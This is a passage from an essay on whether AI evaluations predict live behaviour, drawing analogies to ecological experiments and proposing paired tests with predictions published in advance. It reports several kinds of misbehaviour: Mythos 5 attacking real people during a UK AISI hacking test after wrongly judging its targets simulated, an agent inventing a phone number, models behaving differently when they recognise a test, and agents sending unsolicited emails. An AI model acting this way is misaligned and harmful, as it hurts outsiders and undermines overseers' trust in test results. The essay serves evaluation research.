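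This seems to conflict with the drop from 34 to 7 percent, but the line added to Fable's instructions also gave the purpose of the test, which was to measure behaviour. Both results fit the idea that a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than whether the model detects a test. If so, A has no single value, and a test can overstate or understate bad behaviour.

In the App Store test, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated, because capable models often work this out anyway and because publishing the app would demonstrate the ability whether or not it knew. They also told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which they think may have encouraged it to invent a phone number instead of asking for one.

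Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then rebuilt the situation as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). As in the original incident, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

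Here the simulation reproduced what had happened live, which makes it a useful model of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the AI described the setting as a simulation in its reasoning. That seems right, since the AI had reasoned the same way when it was dealing with real people.

Better behaviour in newer models is also hard to interpret if they can recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause may be better training or a greater tendency to recognise the test, and repeating the same test could not distinguish between these explanations.

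### A paired experiment

OpenAI has begun to compare tests with live use routinely. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and in use, simulated deployment, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. These comparisons can show how much a test differs from ordinary use. To learn whether a simulation predicts the effect of a change, researchers would have to make the same change in the simulation and in live use.

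The ecological record suggests publishing a prediction from simulations before experimenting on the live system. Suppose the operators of a market for AI agents are considering whether to show buyers the complaints against each seller. Researchers would first run simulated copies of the market with and without these records, using the models that are common on the live market. Before changing the live market, they would publish a prediction of the direction, size and timing of the effect, for example that complaints will fall by 30 to 50 percent within four weeks. The live result could then prove them wrong. If they already knew that result, they could adjust almost any simulation until it looked right.

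They would then introduce the records on the live market and leave a similar market unchanged for comparison. Two sections of the same market would be a poor substitute, because the same agents may trade in both and carry habits from one to the other, much as chemicals passed through Skelly's mesh enclosures.

The reference market also has to run a similar mixture of models. Suppose complaints arise in 10 percent of sales on both markets, and a new version of one model cuts the rate for its own sales to 5 percent. If that model handles 80 percent of sales on the treated market and 20 percent on the reference market, complaints will fall to 6 percent and 9 percent respectively. The researchers would attribute a drop of three percentage points to the records even if the records had no effect.

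A long record from before the change guards against this, because it shows how much the difference between the two markets moves when a new model comes out. With releases 10 to 12 weeks apart, six months of earlier data would probably include two, while one month might include none.

Finally, the researchers could hide the records again. If complaints returned to their old level, a coincidence would be much less likely, as it was in Lake 304. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because sellers may have learned honest habits that outlast the records, or something else may have reduced complaints all along. The simulation could help here. The researchers can't erase what human buyers have learned, but they can erase the simulated agents' notes in half the copies and see whether the habits disappear too.

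A failed prediction would also be informative. If the simulated market got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, researchers could still use it to screen ideas. If it got the direction wrong, they would know to look for something the simulation left out.

### Experimenting on a platform that people use

Few people lived near the lakes that Schindler's team polluted, but a live platform has users, most of whom have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Rahwan and colleagues warned in 2019 that interventions could harm ordinary users, and called for careful oversight and standard ethical rules. They also warned that researchers could break a platform's terms of service by using false identities, or face legal action from a company whose reputation their findings had damaged. Kapoor and colleagues now ask AI companies to promise not to pursue outside evaluators whose safety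 tests break the usual terms.

As precautions, the researchers stopped two rehearsals before the submission step to avoid adding to Apple's queue, checked on the agent daily, and told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them. They still missed the invented phone number, so they recommend a second program that watches the agent and flags problems as they happen. They cite AI Village, a public project where agents pursuing open-ended goals together tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

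Much worse happened in the AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The internet access made the test realistic, but it also made this harm possible. An ecologist who leaves a lake's outflow open accepts the same trade-off, usually to keep the water chemistry realistic.

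UK AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen and reassessed how it designs the tests, and that it could resume most of them by October. Some tests of dangerous abilities probably belong in closed environments permanently, even if that makes them less realistic.

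For live experiments with milder risks, researchers could start with changes that protect people, such as the complaint records. But hiding the records again would remove a protection that buyers had come to rely on, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow it. To avoid taking that protection away, researchers could introduce the records on one market now and on the reference market six months later. If complaints fell on each market soon after the records were introduced there, the drops would be unlikely to be a coincidence.
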